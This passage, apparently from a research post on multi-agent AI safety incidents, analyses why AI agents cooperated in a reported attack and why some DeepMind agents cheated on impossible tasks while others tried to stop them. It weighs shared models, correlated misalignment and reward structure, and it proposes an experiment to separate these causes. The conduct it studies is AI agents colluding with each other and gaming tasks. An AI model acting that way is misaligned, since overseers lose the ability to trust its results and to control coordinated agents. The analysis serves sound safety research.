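About 95% of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on OpenAI's research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, so agents can cooperate without running on exactly the same model. But both models came from OpenAI and were of similar size, so this is weak evidence about whether agents running on rival developers' models would cooperate. GPT-5.6 Sol's small share doesn't show that its agents were less likely to join, because OpenAI may have started few agents on that model.

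Similar training may still have made cooperation easier. Wijk and colleagues noticed that agents often understood messages that seemed too short to make sense on their own, perhaps because the sender was the same model, or a similar one, working on a similar task. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson warns that misalignment that develops during a task might also be correlated across copies of a model.

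DeepMind's agents are a reason not to rely too much on that idea. All 100 ran on one model, yet some cheated while others tried to stop them. This is also evidence against a simple version of the alliance argument, which says that copies that reason alike will always side with each other. Small differences in what each agent had seen, and when, were apparently enough to divide them.

Rewards may explain more of the contrast. OpenAI's agents did not share a score, but all of them could pass at once, so an agent lost little by helping a peer. At DeepMind, one agent's success removed a problem from the other agents' lists. The two cases also differ in the model, the instructions, the difficulty of the tasks and the complaints channel, so they cannot show whether rewards made the difference. Researchers could separate these causes by giving identical agents the same impossible tasks in a sealed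 simulation and varying only whether one agent's success reduces another's score. They could then repeat the test with a complaints channel that someone answers, and with models from different developers.
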